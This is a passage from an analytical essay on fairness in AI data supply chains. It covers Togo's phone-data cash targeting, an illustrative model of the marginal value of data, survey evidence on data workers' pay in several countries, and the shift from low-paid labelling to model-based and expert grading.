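People are usually paid once for a recording that can train many models. Chan and colleagues noted in 2021 that no successful large-scale scheme paid people for the continued use of their data in machine learning. A single payment isn't unfair in itself. Actors accept one for a television advertisement, but their contracts commonly limit where and for how long the advertisement can run. The woman in Caracas typically has neither such limits nor an agent to ask for them.

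A poor person who declines to sell her data loses only the fee, but that fee matters more to her than it would to someone with savings. Whether the deal is extraction depends mainly on the contract. It is an ordinary purchase if the buyer explains the purpose, sets an end date and excludes the seller's relatives from the data. The deal comes close to extraction when the buyer takes unlimited rights for a few dollars and counts on the seller being unable to refuse.

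### Cash aid by phone record in Togo

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government of Togo used phone records to decide who would receive emergency cash. This is the hardest case for the test because the people whose records the government used were poor and had no say, but the purpose was to give poor people money.

Togo's Novissi programme began in April 2020 by paying about 510,000 informal workers, most of them in and around the capital. The government and the charity GiveDirectly then wanted to reach the rural poor, but they had enough money for only 29% of the people in the areas they chose, and the country had no register of household incomes.

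Aiken and colleagues first used the satellite estimates, which cover the country in squares 2.4 km wide, to rank Togo's 397 cantons (small districts) by wealth, and the government chose the poorest 100. They then surveyed 8,915 mobile subscribers by phone about their living conditions and matched the answers to records from Togo's two phone companies. These records show how people use their phones but not what they say. A program learned which patterns of use went with poverty and gave each subscriber a score. People in the 100 cantons who registered by phone and had low enough scores received the money through their phones.

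The researchers compared this with other methods the government could have used. The table shows how many of the poorest 29% each method would have reached. It also gives each method's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen poor person as poorer than a randomly chosen person who is not poor (random guessing would give 0.50).

| Method | Share of the poorest reached | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30% | 0.50 |
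| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 33% | 0.59 |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 39% | 0.64 |
| The poorest occupations | 41% | 0.61 |
| Phone records and machine learning | 47% | 0.70 |

The phone method did best, but it still missed 53% of the people it was meant to find. A good household register would have done better. In a simulated national programme, the phone method reached 50% of the poorest, and a formula based on detailed household surveys reached 63%.

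Other obstacles excluded even more people. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. If these steps were independent of each other and of the algorithm's errors, which they probably were not, only about 14% of the poorest would have received money. In rural areas, 71% of men and 33% of women owned a phone. The researchers found that the algorithm did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they tested this on households with phone records, so the result does not cover women without phones.

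In *A critical framing of data for development*, Mussgnug and Leonelli criticise the scheme from the perspective of philosophy of science. They complain that phone companies handed over sensitive records, which are hard to make anonymous, without subscribers' informed consent. The timing supports this complaint, since the team calculated the scores about a month before people registered and so also scored people who never applied for aid. They also warn of "function creep", in which a state or company reuses a system for something else, such as surveillance or targeted selling. Finally, they object that such schemes measure the algorithm against a rough proxy for poverty as if the proxy were the truth.

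The objection about proxies is partly right. The rural programme measured poverty with a formula that captured only about 48% of the variation in household consumption. But the national simulation used consumption directly, and the phone method did about as well there, with an AUC of 0.73, so the proxy does not account for the result.

The warning about function creep is more serious. Aiken and colleagues found that when the phone data or the model was about 18 months old, the method lost nearly all its advantage over choosing recipients by district. A government that wants to keep using it therefore needs fresh records repeatedly, so emergency access can become permanent.

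Mussgnug and Leonelli also think that research of this kind concentrates on who should get aid and neglects the wider design of the policy. The Togo study did compare its method with dividing a $4 million budget equally among all 154,238 registrants, which would have given each about $26. The researchers calculated that well-designed targeting did more good, but they treated the budget as fixed, and its size is one of the things critics of targeting want to debate.

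Work in Afghanistan suggests that the method can succeed elsewhere. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) tested it on households in an anti-poverty programme and found it nearly as accurate as surveys of wealth and consumption. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, reports an AUC of 0.68 for the method, compared with 0.73 for an asset survey and 0.71 for a consumption survey. DARPA, the American military's research agency, helped to fund the Afghan study. This shows that the military is also interested in the technique, but not that anyone misused the records.

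Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, asked 32 people in rural Togo what they thought about the use of phone records. The participants worried less about surveillance than about shame, jealousy and their own autonomy. In early interviews, people had struggled to answer because they did not know what the records contained, and some thought the phone company kept the content of their calls. The researchers then made pictures to explain the records. So a consent form alone would have achieved little in 2020, but it was possible to explain the data to villagers.

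The interviews suggest that outside critics and villagers fear different things. Someone the computer has classed as very poor may worry more about a neighbour finding out than about a ministry knowing. But the sample was small, two of the paper's authors had helped to design the aid scheme, and the villagers' lack of worry about surveillance does not show that the risk is low.

Togo's scheme fails on consent. People could avoid a score only by giving up their phones, and they had no control over how their data was used later. But tens of thousands of them received money in a crisis, and the method found more of the poor than the available alternatives did. Kahn and colleagues point out that international law lets governments set aside parts of the right to privacy, including informed consent, when an emergency makes this necessary and the measure is proportionate. A lockdown that stopped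 people from working is such an emergency. What happened in 2020 was therefore not extraction, though it would become so if the phone companies or the state kept the scores and used them to sell loans or watch opponents.

### The harm of being left out

Refusing to collect poor people's data can hurt them too. Chan and colleagues describe 2017 research on ImageNet and OpenImages, two large collections of pictures used to train image recognition models. Both contained disproportionately many pictures from the United States and Europe, and models trained on them recognised bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan less accurately than American ones. Research from 2019 found that searches for words such as "wedding" or "spices" brought up very different pictures in different languages, and that publicly available systems often failed on the pictures from poorer countries. Image models have improved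 greatly since then, so these results are better evidence of how the problem arises than of how large it is now.

Being left out of official records can do much more harm than a misread wedding photograph. Birhane describes Kenya's plan for a national biometric identity scheme, which required applicants to show documents such as a birth certificate. Some ethnic and religious minorities had long had trouble getting these documents, and without the new identity they might find it hard to register a business, get a job or travel. Similarly, a rural woman in Togo without a phone could not get the money because nobody had collected her data.

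Chan and colleagues accept that representative data is crucial, but they reply that including people in a dataset gives them no power over it. A company that adds examples of Ethiopian weddings to its training data still decides what the model is for and keeps the profit. They quote Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages who refuse to be "just annotators or translators".

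More data may not describe people correctly. Chan and colleagues cite research in India where several people share a device, which mixes their behaviour in one record. Phone sharing is also common in Togo. Pictures from poor countries often show an outsider's view.

The reply is convincing about equality, but people can benefit from a system without having power over it. A patient is better off if a model diagnoses her illness correctly, even if she has no say in the company that owns it. Other systems benefit the people in the data less clearly. Birhane mentions that facial recognition has arrived in Harare, Kampala and Johannesburg, and questions how accurate it is on African faces. Training it on more African faces would probably reduce wrongful arrests but also make it more effective at tracking everyone else.

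The objection gives developers a good reason to collect data from poor people, but it doesn't justify collecting it on bad terms. Working with a community throughout, as the Māori station Te Hiku Media did, is slower and costs more than copying whatever is online. Developers who say they want to include everyone should expect to pay for it.

### Why one person's data seems worthless

A company can truthfully tell almost anyone who asks for payment that their data is worth next to nothing. It does not follow that everyone's data together is worth little. An invented example shows why. Suppose that the data of N people is worth

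V(N) = $1 million × ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm, a function that keeps rising but more and more slowly. The formula is purely illustrative, and its shape stands for the common experience that each extra example teaches a model less than the one before.

With a million people, the data is worth $1 million × ln(1,000,000), or about $13.8 million. If one person leaves, the value falls by $1 million × ln(1,000,000 ÷ 999,999), which is almost exactly $1. Economists call this the person's marginal contribution. A company that pays each person $1 spends $1 million, about 7% of the value, and keeps the other $12.8 million.

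The rest of the value comes from the people who joined before each newcomer. The second person to join adds about $693,000, the thousandth adds about $1,000 and the millionth adds $1. But once everyone has joined, the order in which they joined no longer matters. The company loses only $1 if any one of them leaves, so it has no reason to pay any of them more than that.

People who bargain together can threaten to leave together. The next table shows what the company would lose.

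| People who leave, out of a million | Value lost | Loss per person who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1.00 |
| 500,000 | $0.69 million | $1.39 |
| 900,000 | $2.3 million | $2.56 |
| 990,000 | $4.6 million | $4.65 |
| 999,999 | $13.8 million | $13.82 |

Bargaining together helps only a little until nearly everyone has joined. If half of the people stop supplying data, the company loses only 5% of the value, because the other half still supply most of what the model needs. An association of data subjects would have to sign up almost everyone whose data could replace its members' data, including people in other countries. This is much harder than organising a factory, where half the workforce can usually stop production.

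The example shows that a price of $1 is almost no guide to how much the company gained from the group. It does not show what anyone deserves. The company would also lose the whole $13.8 million without its engineers and computers, and it is not always unfair to pay people their marginal contribution, which is roughly how markets price wheat.

Rare data is a partial exception. The first thousand wedding pictures from Ethiopia may add much more to a collection than another thousand from America, if it already has millions of American ones. Small language communities can therefore have more bargaining power than you would expect from their size, if someone wants to build a product for them and cannot get the recordings elsewhere.

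Kenya's court order had roughly the same effect as a collective walkout, but nobody had to organise the 350,000 people who had queued. In the example, losing that many people out of a million would cost the company about $430,000, or 3% of the value. World survived the real loss. Nine months after the regulator confirmed the deletion, the company was launching new identity checks for banks, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026).

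## Who does data work, for whom, and at what pay

Data labour is the paid work that data workers do. Producing data without pay, such as by posting photographs, is unpaid data production, even when the activity is the same. In the 1990s, for example, tens of thousands of volunteers looked after chatrooms for the internet company AOL, which is roughly what paid content moderators do now. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* that the volunteers eventually protested and sued, and that the case was settled for $15 million in 2011.

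Data work is only one kind of online gig work, which also includes freelance design, programming and translation for clients found through websites. Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024), in *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish data work from freelancing by the size and complexity of the tasks, how the two sides agree on terms, and pay. A designer can negotiate a fee for a logo, while an annotator can only accept or ignore an offer of one cent a label. The paper cites International Labour Organization (ILO) estimates that freelancers on platforms earn $7.60 an hour on average and data workers $3.30. A study that combines the two groups will therefore overstate annotators' pay.

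The limits of data work are less clear. Raymond and colleagues count paid "likes" and channel subscriptions as data work "to different degrees", because recommendation algorithms learn from them. By that standard, almost anything people do online for money is data work. It seems more useful to keep the term for work where the buyer wants the data or the judgement itself. Someone who buys a thousand likes wants to look popular, and the effect on the algorithm is a by-product.

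### Microtask platforms and outsourcing firms

Suppose the developer of the Swahili maize chatbot needs labels for 100,000 photographs of leaves. It can post the job on a microtask platform or hire an outsourcing firm.

On a platform, the developer writes the instructions, splits the job into small tasks and sets a price for each. Workers log in from home and take the tasks the platform's software offers them. The developer accepts or rejects the results, and the worker usually gets nothing for a rejected task. Miceli and Posada found instructions warning that people who gave low-quality answers would be "banned and not paid". Another client told workers that it would not pay for any laser scan of a street in which the data had shifted. The fault lay in the client's data, but workers had to inspect each scan before they started or risk working for nothing. They also could not tell the client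 about mistakes in the instructions.

Since platform workers count as self-employed, neither the platform nor the client is legally their employer. Sometimes another company operates between the worker and the platform. Workers reach UHRS, Microsoft's internal platform, through vendors such as Clickworker and Appen, which handle registration and payment. Raymond and colleagues' Egyptian respondents had used UHRS more than any other platform. One respondent said the money went from UHRS to Clickworker, stayed there for 39 days, moved to PayPal, and reached the worker's card only at the start of the next month.

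If the developer hires an outsourcing firm instead, the two companies agree on a price for the whole job. Miceli and Posada report that each label costs considerably more this way, and that many clients pay the difference because they expect better data and can talk to a manager. The firm recruits and trains the staff and sets their wages. At the Argentine firm in their study, project managers wrote the instructions with the largest client, team leaders answered questions, and quality analysts checked the results.

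Employees normally keep their basic wage when a client is unhappy with a batch, but firms pass part of the cost on to them. GIZ describes workers losing bonuses and doing unpaid overtime when they miss accuracy targets of 98% to 99%. The bonuses can make up 50% to 70% of a worker's pay. In the Philippines, a whole team can lose its days off because one member fell short. GIZ's account is based on 38 interviews with experts, three regional consultations and other people's research, so it is more reliable on how such penalties work than on how common they are.

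The outsourcing firm is the employer on paper, though the client may control much of the work. Casilli and colleagues found that French companies supervised their contractors' staff in Madagascar so closely that the companies had a "quasi-employee" relationship with these workers, without an employer's obligations under French law. GIZ reports that some Kenyan contracts end just before workers would qualify for regular employment benefits.

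| | Microtask platform | Outsourcing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the price? | The client sets a price per task | Client and firm agree on a price, and the firm sets wages |
| Who checks quality? | The client and the platform's software | Team leaders and quality analysts |
| Who bears rejected work? | The worker, who gets nothing for it | The firm, and then staff through lost bonuses and unpaid overtime |
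| Who is the employer? | Usually nobody | The firm, often on short contracts |

GIZ lists several arrangements that fall between these two or outside them. Some platforms specialise in harder tasks, such as labelling laser scans, and require workers to complete training first. They pay somewhat more but still do not guarantee an income. Large technology companies keep small in-house teams for sensitive data. In September 2025, Uber began a pilot in 12 Indian cities that lets its drivers also label data through the company.

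### How to calculate the effective hourly wage

A price per task says little about what a worker earns, because it leaves out rejected work and unpaid time. The effective hourly wage takes both into account:

effective hourly wage = (tasks completed × price per task × share accepted − fees) ÷ (hours spent on tasks + unpaid hours)

Unpaid hours include searching for tasks, taking qualification tests and redoing work. Suppose an annotator labels 400 images in an hour at one cent each. The client may believe that it pays $4 an hour, but if it rejects a tenth of the labels, she earns 400 × $0.01 × 0.9 = $3.60. If she also spent half an hour looking for the job, her effective wage is $3.60 ÷ 1.5 = $2.40 an hour.

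The result changes quickly when conditions get worse.

| Share rejected | Unpaid time per hour of labelling | Effective hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $4.00 |
| 10% | 30 minutes | $2.40 |
| 30% | 30 minutes | $1.87 |
| 10% | 1 hour | $1.80 |
| 30% | 1 hour | $1.40 |

In this example, another half-hour of searching lowers the annotator's wage slightly more than a threefold rise in rejections does. A platform could therefore raise wages by making suitable tasks easier to find, without charging clients more.

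The same calculation works for salaried staff. A firm that pays $300 a month for 22 eight-hour days pays $1.70 an hour. If the staff stay an extra unpaid hour each day to meet their targets, the hourly wage falls to $1.52. If half the salary is a bonus, a worker who misses it gets $150 for those 198 hours, or 76 cents an hour.

Hourly pay figures are hard to compare unless the researchers say which hours they counted. Raymond and colleagues quote an ILO average of $4.43 an hour from 2018, and Casilli and colleagues quote the ILO's $3.30 from 2021. The second figure is about a quarter lower. Pay may have fallen, but a gap of about that size would also appear if the first figure counted only paid time and the second included 20 minutes of unpaid time for every paid hour.

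### Four countries between 2018 and 2023

Casilli and colleagues surveyed data workers in Venezuela, Brazil, Madagascar and France. Most of their fieldwork took place before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so it is best read as evidence about that earlier period.

| Country | Completed questionnaires | Where respondents worked | What the work meant to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 283 | Two international platforms | Main source of income for three quarters |
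| Brazil | 477 | One international platform | Only source of income for about a third |
| Madagascar | 296 | Mostly small local firms | Often a first formal job after university |
| France | 909 | One Paris-based platform | Extra income for over two thirds |

Venezuelans joined the platforms in large numbers from about 2017, when inflation was destroying the value of local wages. The platforms paid in hard currency, even for tasks worth a few cents. Many people worked full time and started very early in the morning to match American clients' business hours. Power cuts and old computers caused mistakes, which meant some work went unpaid. Withdrawing earnings could also be difficult, and some people used the black market or cryptocurrency to convert them into local currency.

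In Brazil and France, data work attracted people who were badly off by their own country's standards and whose other options were bad. Almost two thirds of the Brazilian respondents were women, and their average family income was about 30% below that of the general population. The French respondents were also mostly women, often with children, and more than one in five lived below the poverty line. So data work isn't confined to poor countries.

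Madagascar shows why a country might have outsourcing firms instead of platform work. Many people there had no internet connection good enough to work from home, so small companies provided the computers and the connection. Most of their staff were better paid and better protected than people in informal jobs. But about half of the staff's pay depended on performance, and workers complained that their pay was low for the cost of living in the capital, especially if they had young children. The French clients kept control of the work, so the companies had few management jobs for staff to move up to.

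### Two surveys of Kenyan workers

Pidoux and colleagues' study, which ran from August 2024 to March 2025, was a joint project of academics, a Swiss data-rights organisation and the African Content Moderators Union. The team first mapped the industry, using company websites and what union members knew about their former employers, and identified 17 firms. Ten of these operated in Africa, together covering 43 of the continent's 55 countries, and worked mainly for North American and European clients. Six of the 17 had their headquarters in Africa. The map is not a reliable guide to the industry's size, because it lists one firm, Africashore, as having just over three million employees, which would make it one of the largest employers in the world.

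The union then sent a questionnaire through its network, and 81 people replied. Nearly all were content moderators, and three did only labelling. Of the 66 who gave a location, 62 were in Kenya. Of the 68 who named an employer, 48 had worked for Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco.

Of the 63 people who answered a question about contract length, 15 had contracts of less than three months, 22 had contracts of six to twelve months, and seven had no contract. Fourteen of the 15 contracts of less than three months were at Sama, but Sama workers also reported 18 of the 20 cases in which a firm had renewed a contract at least three times. A worker can therefore stay with a firm for a long time on a series of short contracts, but the firm can let her go at the end of each one without formally dismissing her.

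Many people worked longer than their contracts required. Contracts for 27 of 61 people set more than eight hours a day, but 38 of 62 said they worked that long.

Of the 58 people who answered the question about pay, 34 earned between $251 and $500 a month, 13 earned less, nine earned more and two preferred not to say. So 47 of the 58, or 81%, earned $500 or less. The published figure is 72.4%, apparently because it leaves out the five people who earned under $100. For someone working 22 eight-hour days a month, $251 to $500 is $1.43 to $2.84 an hour, and less for the many people who worked longer days.

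For *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), Wilson, Mair and colleagues surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers in December 2025 by sending ten questions to a messaging channel run by a local data workers' collective. The respondents' work was closely tied to AI training, since 120 labelled data, 67 moderated content and 33 checked users' preferences, for example in chatbots. Most had done data work for at least four years (85 of 134).

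| Monthly pay before tax | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Under $50 | 15 |
| $50–100 | 12 |
| $100–200 | 35 |
| $200–300 | 42 |
| $300–400 | 17 |
| $400–500 | 12 |
| Over $500 | 1 |

More than three quarters (104 of 134) earned $300 a month or less. Part-time work explains some of the low figures, since 28 people worked less than 30 hours a week, but 70 worked more than 40. Using the midpoint of each person's range, average pay was about $216 a month for 39 hours a week, or roughly $1.27 an hour. This estimate is crude, but no reasonable choice of values within the ranges would bring it near the ILO's $3.30.

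Pay rose with experience and hours but not with exposure to violent or sexual material, even when Wilson and colleagues compared people with similar hours and experience. Moderators who see such material every day apparently get no extra pay for it.

Of the 134 respondents, 79 said they had worked directly for a large technology company, not through an outsourcing firm or platform, and 51 of those named OpenAI. Wilson and colleagues present this as evidence of direct employment, but it is much more likely that many respondents named the company whose product they had worked on. Pidoux and colleagues faced a similar problem when 15 people chose Facebook or its owner Meta as an employer. They noted that some of these people had also named an outsourcing firm, and did not treat the answers as proof of direct employment. If workers are unsure who employs them, they will find it hard to know where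 to take a complaint.

### Platform workers in Egypt and Bangladesh

In 2024, Raymond and colleagues collected 639 complete responses from Egyptian platform workers, the largest sample among the recent studies. Respondents earned an average of $58.76 a month from platforms, while the Egyptian minimum wage was about $147. Raymond and colleagues conclude that data workers earn less than half the minimum wage.

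Egyptian platform workers earned 40% of the minimum wage per month, but this comparison is misleading because respondents spent only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms. By the study's estimate, they earned $1.22 an hour, slightly above the national average of $1.01. Dividing their average monthly earnings by their average monthly hours gives about $1.10. At the national hourly average, Egypt's average monthly salary of $195 corresponds to about 193 hours of work, and the respondents worked about 28% of that. Someone who works 193 hours a month on the minimum wage earns about 76 cents an hour, less than the platform workers did.

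Their main difficulty was therefore getting enough work, at least if they wanted more. Nearly half had another job, so some may have been content with 12 hours a week. But three quarters said they depended on platforms to pay their bills, and 51% of the women and 38% of the men checked for new work more than once a day.

Earnings also varied widely around the average. Almost half of the respondents had earned less than $30 in the previous month, and about 4% had earned more than $300. The largest group had extremely volatile monthly earnings, though the researchers may have overstated the volatility by counting months with no reported income as zero.

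Getting paid could itself be costly. Some banks would no longer deal with PayPal, and 120 respondents used unofficial middlemen in the United Arab Emirates to bring their earnings home. One worker claimed that tasks which paid $20 in Egypt paid $450 abroad, but nobody in the study checked this.

Raymond and colleagues compare their results with the ILO's from 2018 and write that hourly rates "remain frozen". Their figures do not show this, since $1.22 is far below the ILO's $4.43. They also describe the $4.43 as an average for workers in 75 countries in one place and for developing countries in another. The comparison is too confused to show whether pay has risen or fallen.

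Research on Bangladesh describes working life in detail but includes little about rates of pay. For *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) spent eight months between May 2024 and August 2025 with platform workers in Dhaka and Jashore. They interviewed 34 people, found through training centres, charities, leaflets and social media, and sat in on about 60 hours of classes. Only 15 of the 34 did data annotation. Many of the others were designers or web developers, so much of the study is about online gig work in general.

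The study is mainly useful here because it shows costs that pay surveys miss. One man, whom the authors call Abdullah, left a shop job that paid $100 a month and borrowed from his family to train. He now does annotation, data entry and design. He has no computer, so for three years he has rented a desk at the training centre, where he works up to eight hours a day. He still needs a part-time job at a fuel station, which pays $90 a month. A proper calculation of his wage would subtract the desk rent and spread the cost of the course over the years he uses the training.

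Workers may have to stay available to clients even in time that looks free. Half of the participants described constant pressure to respond. Some had learned to answer every client within an hour and to always send the last message in a conversation. One man's ranking fell after he went on holiday with his family. These rules matter most to freelancers who deal with clients directly, and an annotator on a microtask platform may never exchange a message with anyone. But annotators who also take freelance jobs, as Abdullah does, can face the demands of both kinds of work.

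The Bangladeshi participants were also less educated than the data workers in most other studies. Only eight of the 34 had a university degree, and nine had no more than primary education. Recruiting through training centres and charities probably explains part of the difference. Still, the difference is some evidence that surveys on international platforms miss people with less schooling.

### Are these wages low for the countries concerned?

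Data workers' pay in Kenya is low compared with the country's average wage. Wilson and colleagues put that average at $540 a month and Pidoux and colleagues put it at $590, both using figures from the same data company. At least 133 of Wilson and colleagues' 134 respondents earned less than $540. But most Kenyans probably earn less than the average too, because a few high salaries pull it up and official earnings figures tend to cover formal jobs better than informal ones.

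Data workers' pay looks better when compared with what Kenya's poorest workers earn. Low-wage earners made about $105 a month in 2023, according to TechCabal. The most common pay in Wilson and colleagues' survey was $200 to $300, two to three times as much. But 27 respondents earned under $100, although some or all of them may have worked part-time.

In Egypt, data workers' hourly pay was close to or above the national average, but their monthly income was far below the minimum wage. Egyptian labour law doesn't guarantee platform workers the minimum wage anyway, because that guarantee still depends on having a conventional employer.

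None of these surveys compares pay with a living wage, the amount a worker needs to support a household at a basic but decent standard. It is usually higher than the legal minimum and varies with family size and local rents. If a Nairobi annotator earns $250 a month and supports three other people, each of them has about $2 a day at market exchange rates. A single person who shares a flat could live much better on the same salary. Most of the Kenyan respondents were between 20 and 30, but Wilson and colleagues did not ask them how many people lived on their pay.

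GIZ cites press reports from 2023 that American contractors earned about $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, while Kenyans doing similar work earned less than $2. The gap in living standards is smaller, because rent and food cost far less in Nairobi than in most American cities. But clients compare the pay in dollars, and a saving of that size gives them a strong reason to send the work to Kenya.

### How recruitment affects the results

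Both Kenyan samples came through workers' organisations. People join a union's network partly because something has gone wrong at work, and 67 of the 81 people in the mapping study were unemployed when they answered. Such a group will contain more people with grievances than the workforce as a whole. The researchers also based the questionnaire on union members' experiences, so respondents saw a list of problems the union already knew about. Of 63 people, 56 named low pay as a problem and 52 named fear of reprisal. This is good evidence that these problems exist, but weak evidence of what share of all moderators would agree.

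The figures for pay and hours are probably less affected, because people who are angry with an employer still know roughly what they were paid. The direction of any bias is also unclear, since union members might come from the worst workplaces or might be experienced people who earned more than most. A bigger problem is that former employees were describing jobs they may have left several years earlier. Most of them had worked for one firm, Sama, so the study is better evidence about that firm than about data work in Africa.

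Recruiting through unions also has an advantage, because the workers' organisations could reach people whom an employer would never have put forward. A company that lets researchers in can choose whom they meet, and employees may be afraid to speak in front of a manager. The authors told respondents that the survey was anonymous, yet only 14 people who still had jobs took part.

Recruiting on platforms, as Raymond and colleagues did, has different problems. It reaches only people who are active on the site and willing to spend half an hour on a survey. It misses people who were banned or who quit because they earned too little. These gaps probably make platform work look better than it is.

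The studies are also less independent than they seem. Mophat Okinyi, a former Sama employee and a union organiser, co-wrote both Kenyan studies, and some people may have answered both surveys. GIZ consulted him and Kauna Malgwi, who co-wrote the mapping study with him, among other experts. Casilli and Paola Tubaro worked on both the four-country study and the Egyptian one. Agreement among these four studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four by unconnected researchers, though the overlap doesn't make the findings wrong.

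Even so, the results for hourly pay are fairly consistent. The Egyptian survey, which involved no union, gives $1.10 to $1.22 an hour. The Kenyan survey gives about $1.27, and the mapping study gives mostly between $1.43 and $2.84 before accounting for unpaid overtime. Workers' organisations may well have influenced how common complaints appear, but they can hardly explain why pay was also low in a survey that respondents found on a task website. For much better estimates, researchers would need payroll records from outsourcing firms and complete task logs from platforms, including the time between tasks.

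### How many data workers there are

Nobody has a reliable count of data workers. The largest figure in circulation is the World Bank's estimate of 154 to 435 million people, from its 2023 study of online gig work. It covers all online gig workers, including designers, programmers and translators, though some writers give it as the number of data workers. The range is so wide that it is a loose estimate even of that larger group. Casilli and colleagues cite another study's figure of 163 million, which also combines data workers with freelancers.

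Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.9 million Kenyans do some kind of digital labour, about 1.2 million of them as gig workers. Only some of these people label data or moderate content. A narrower estimate for France is that about 260,000 people had done data work on platforms by around 2019.

Platforms publish how many people have registered with them, and Clickworker alone had about 4.5 million by 2023 or 2024. Adding up these figures would count many people more than once, because workers often have accounts on several sites. It would also include people who signed up, found no work and never came back, but miss everyone in the offices of outsourcing firms. Some of those employees are hard to find in any statistics. Union members told Pidoux and colleagues that firms may describe themselves as call centres and hire moderators as "customer service representatives".

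Several million people may well have done some data work, but probably far fewer make a living from it, and the two counts could easily differ by a factor of ten. In the Egyptian survey, the average respondent spent less than two hours a day on the platforms.

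## Whether AI still depends on low-paid human work

The first premise of the critics' argument is that machine learning needs large amounts of data and human judgement. Critics usually mean low-paid judgement, and they often conflate the claims that companies built AI with such work, that they need it now, and that they will need it later. There is little doubt about the first claim. The other two depend on how companies train models in late 2026, and training has changed a great deal since it mostly meant paying people to label pictures.

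### How companies replaced simple labelling

Language models now do much of the labelling. The developer of the Swahili maize chatbot could give a model a list of labels and 100,000 farmers' messages, and pay people only to check a sample of the results. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares people with models at telling whether "they" means one person or several, reports that people needed one to two hours for 100 examples. At that speed, people would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours to label all the messages. At $1.27 an hour, the rough average in the Kenyan survey of December 2025, their wages would total $1,270 to $2,540, or 1.3 to 2.5 cents a message. A small model can usually label a short text for less than a cent, so it can undercut people on this kind of job even when their wages are very low.

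AI models also produce training material. Wilson and colleagues give the example of the language model Phi-4, which was trained on about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), around 40% of which other AI models had generated.

Some workers on microtask platforms have automated their own tasks without telling clients. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from such workers and 44 had noticed answers that seemed to come from a language model. Of those 44, 17 had rejected work and seven had withheld payment. No reliable way to detect such text exists, so some honest workers probably lost money. The respondents were mostly academics in Europe and North America, and commercial clients may behave differently. But any client who pays for human judgement and gets a model's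 output has less reason to hire people again.

Developers can now also use another language model to rank a chatbot's replies according to written guidelines, instead of paying data workers to do it. Appen, one of the vendors through which workers reach Microsoft's task platform, lists model-based ranking and synthetic data among its products in *AI Training Data & Human Data for AI Models*.

For some tasks, a computer can check a model's answers, so nobody needs to rank them. It can run code and check whether the output is right, which lets the model improve by trial and error. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a feature on people who train AI, explains that a financial analysis or an advertisement has no such test. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed standards for good work.

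Such a standard is a list of criteria that a model can use to grade replies. For the question about yellow streaks on maize, an agronomist might give five points for naming the likely disease, three for asking how old the plants are and two for suggesting a treatment that the farmer can buy locally. A reply that names the disease and suggests such a treatment, but doesn't ask about the plants' age, scores seven out of ten. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The agronomist writes the list once, and the grading model can apply it to any number of replies.

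Paying an expert to write a grading list isn't necessarily cheaper than hiring raters. According to 科技迷M, each task of this kind takes several hours. Three hours at $85 an hour would cost $255, or about 26 cents a reply if the list is used to grade 1,000 replies. A rater on $1.27 an hour who spent five minutes on each reply would cost 11 cents a reply. The main reason to use experts is their knowledge. *Feeding the machine* gives the example of medical advice, which only someone with medical training can judge properly.

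### What the annotation companies spend

Early in the AI boom, companies such as Scale AI hired people in poor countries to do fairly simple labelling, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. Mercor, founded in 2023, was one of the first to pay skilled Americans large sums to train models, and most of its competitors have followed. Many of them also build "environments", in which AI agents practise real-world tasks. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg describe lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs who grade models' answers.

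Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents seen by The Information. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Contractors receive 60 to 70% of what clients pay, according to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*.

By August, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $930 a week each, more than four times the Kenyan respondents' average monthly earnings. Sacra, an investor research site, puts average expert pay at over $85 an hour, so $930 is only about 11 hours' work.

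Figures for the whole industry are less reliable. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) credits TIME with an estimate that each leading AI laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on data from people. Lu writes for a recruiting company, which benefits if this market looks large.

| Work | Reported pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive specialists | $500 or more | Lu |
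| Average expert at Mercor | Over $85 | Sacra |
| Copywriter answering a recruiter's advertisement | From $45 | 科技迷M |
| Entry-level annotator for an AI laboratory | $15 | Lu |
| Kenyan data worker, December 2025 | About $1.27 | Calculated from Wilson and colleagues |

Low-paid workers can work most of the hours even when they receive a small share of the spending. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on human work, with 95% going to experts at $85 an hour and 5% to data workers at $1.27 an hour. The experts would work about 11 million hours and the data workers about 39 million, or 78% of the total. Sacra estimates that Scale AI has about 300,000 contractors, ten times as many as Mercor, but it is unclear how many of them are active or where they live.

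Better pay has not made the work secure. 科技迷M describes Katya, a content marketer who lost work to AI and then took a job with Mercor writing sample questions, ideal answers and grading criteria. The project stopped two days after she began and was soon cancelled. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, so many of these experts probably lack strong bargaining power. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report, lists low wages, waiting for tasks and unpaid training among US data workers' complaints. Many Kenyan and Egyptian annotators also have degrees, and some could presumably do expert work if companies recruited them for it.

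### Which work still goes to low-income workers

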